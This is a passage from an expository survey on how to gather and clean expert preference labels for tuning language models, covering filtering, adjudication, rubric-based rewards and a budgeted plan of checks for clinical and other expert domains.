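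They then kept pairs with well-written prompts whose labels agreed with the reward model, and dropped those whose preferred output scored low. A Llama model tuned on the resulting 170,000 pairs averaged 54.2 over 14 benchmarks, against 54.0 for one tuned on Tulu's considerably larger dataset, the best single dataset. But it scored lower on following instructions, writing code and solving competition mathematics. The filter had removed many requests for information and reasoning. Adding back 20,000 pairs chosen by task, some with less well-written prompts, raised the average to 56.0 and corrected all three weaknesses. In medicine, the same kind of filter could remove many cases of rare diseases, because they are harder to judge.

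Strict filtering can work if candidate answers cost little to produce and score. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Mistral 7B write 54,236 answers and used language models to score them for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. They kept the 1,871 that were clearly good or clearly bad on all three. Tuning on these gave 7.50 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a general conversation test, compared with 7.10 for an equal number of randomly chosen answers and 7.41 before tuning. The method labels answers individually and doesn't form pairs. It brought no improvement on MT-Bench with a stronger Llama model, and Mistral's mathematics score fell. Such strict filtering would be hard to justify if experts had judged all the candidates, because it discards 97% of them.

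Training can give doubtful pairs less influence instead of discarding them. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to estimate how large and how certain the difference in each pair is, then sets $\beta$ for each pair, from 0.03 for a doubtful difference to 0.3 for a large and certain one. This improved the length-controlled win rate on two of four models compared with a single well-chosen $\beta$. Experts could supply the same information by marking each choice as sure or unsure, which takes a second or two, but the experiment doesn't show how well this would work.

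Wang and colleagues found that disagreement was more useful after training, for choosing which posts the model should answer. They tuned GPT-4o with extra weight on high-agreement pairs, then ranked posts by a score combining annotator agreement with the model's own confidence. Accuracy rose from 82.8% to 96.2% when the model answered only the top half. New posts have no annotators, so agreement must be predicted from the text, and accuracy was then 88.7%. A clinic could similarly have a person answer the kinds of questions that divided its experts.

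### Having another expert decide

In adjudication, another expert reviews a disputed label and makes the final decision. EDOS, another collection that Wang and colleagues used, includes both the votes of three trained annotators and a final label decided by experts. The annotators disagreed on 22% of its 20,000 posts, and the final label differed from their majority vote on 946 posts, or 4.7%. If all 946 were disputed, the experts overruled the majority in about a fifth of disputes.

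Reviewing only disputed items would save more than three-quarters of the adjudicator's time in a collection like this, but it would miss every mistake that the annotators shared. It also settles every dispute by one person's standard, so the adjudicator should record the reason for each decision and turn recurring reasons into instructions, to keep the same disputes from recurring in the next batch.

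### Replacing one choice with written criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. For the discharge summary about pneumonia and warfarin, it might require the correct instruction about warfarin, the correct dose of doxycycline and the date of the blood test. A model or a person checks each criterion, and the weighted total is used as the reward in reinforcement learning or to rank outputs and form pairs. If the better of two summaries has the wrong antibiotic dose, it gets no credit for the dose under a rubric, whereas an overall preference would reward the error along with the rest of the summary.

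Experts can write the criteria or correct a draft. In the project by Lyu and colleagues, one physician reviewed each draft rubric for wrong, unclear or missing items, and a second audited the changes. The rubric was final only when both agreed. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise clinical evidence, describes a stricter procedure that is still under way. Physicians independently mark every criterion "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure", and settle their differences in writing before any rubric becomes final. The planned report will include how many criteria they kept, changed and removed, which would directly measure how far a model's or researcher's draft falls short of what physicians want.

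Many training projects have language models write the rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a model a medical question and a reference answer, and asks it for essential, important and optional criteria, as well as pitfalls, each clear enough for a non-expert to apply. *ConRub-Med* (2026) combines criteria on which several models agree, so that the reward doesn't depend on one model's habits. It also cites the RubricBench benchmark, which found a persistent gap between expert-written and model-written rubrics. Agreement between models doesn't necessarily close that gap, since they can all leave out the same warning.

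Experts can disagree even when they apply the same written criteria. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), groups of 90 and 45 physicians separately checked answers to 250 Chinese medical cases against the same rubrics, with up to 30 criteria per answer. Agreement was substantial overall but depended on which model had written the answer. About 6% of cases fell below 0.6 on a score that counts "met" and "not met" equally for the three models with the highest agreement, compared with more than 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. HealthBench's physicians also disagreed fairly often about single criteria. However, the finance experts in *AgenticFinBench* agreed more on narrow questions than on overall preferences.

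In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers did worse with detailed criteria than when they simply chose a document, which is evidence against assuming that rubrics are better in law. However, much of the advantage of choosing was associated with document length. The criteria may have kept the lawyers from rewarding length, or may have led them to overlook qualities the criteria didn't cover.

Rubrics seem most useful where a serious error is easy to name, such as a wrong dose or a repealed statute. They are less suited to qualities like warmth, which experts recognise but struggle to break into parts. To compare methods fairly, researchers would give the same experts the same number of hours for each method and have other experts judge the tuned models.

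### Faults that remain

None of these methods corrects a mistake that all the experts share. If every chemist relies on the same misleading energy estimate, RE-PO will rate them all as reliable, the soft labels will be close to unanimous, and filtering for agreement will keep the worst labels. A rubric written by the same chemists might include the estimate as a criterion. Only evidence from outside the panel, such as a crystal structure, would reveal the problem.

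Shortcut features also remain a problem, because even correct labels can teach a model the experts' writing style. The remedy is to change the outputs, for example by minimal revision. When the label errors follow a shortcut, RE-PO can make matters worse, as Dr. DPO did, by giving less weight to the correct labels that contradict it.

Reweighting labels can't supply content that is missing from both outputs, so an expert has to write it. When experts disagree about what the system should do, statistical methods can only combine their judgments, so someone responsible for the system has to choose the standard and publish it.

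### An order of checks for a fixed budget

At about four minutes a judgement, 100 expert hours allow 1,500 judgements. With three experts, a team could spend them in this order:

1. Agree on the standard before labelling starts, and write down what remains in dispute. The three psychiatrists had a joint calibration session and still differed on whether a reply must say that it comes from an AI.
2. Look for shortcuts, which takes no expert time. Check how often length, formatting or authorship alone would predict the label. In the experiment with Pythia, flips that favoured shorter outputs did far more harm than random ones.
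3. Test the experts on pairs with known answers, if the field has any. About 100 judgements, or 7 hours, would have exposed the chemists' reliance on the energy estimate.
4. Have all three experts label the same 100 pairs and repeat 20 of them, which takes 24 hours. Lasting differences, like some of those between the Novartis chemists, call for soft labels or a discussion of the standard, while frequent self-contradiction calls for clearer pairs or more votes.
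5. If the remaining errors look random, spend most of the next 56 hours on new pairs with one label each. At a flip rate of 18%, three such pairs carry about 1.8 times as much information as one pair with three votes, by the squared factor that applies to the corrected loss. Use part of the time to adjudicate labels that a reward model contradicts, because Djuhera and colleagues found many such pairs and some of the labels will be right.
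6. Before filtering anything, train on a random selection of the same size for comparison. Wang and colleagues would otherwise have credited their reliability score with savings that random selection also achieved.
7. Keep the last 13 hours for 200 blind comparisons between the DPO model and a model trained by SFT on the preferred outputs alone, if possible with experts who labelled none of the pairs. Leaving ties aside, the DPO model would have to win about 57% of them to stand out from chance. In the project on Islamic ethics, the expert pairs added too little to SFT to be distinguished from chance, and a team with a similar result should spend its next hours on writing better answers.
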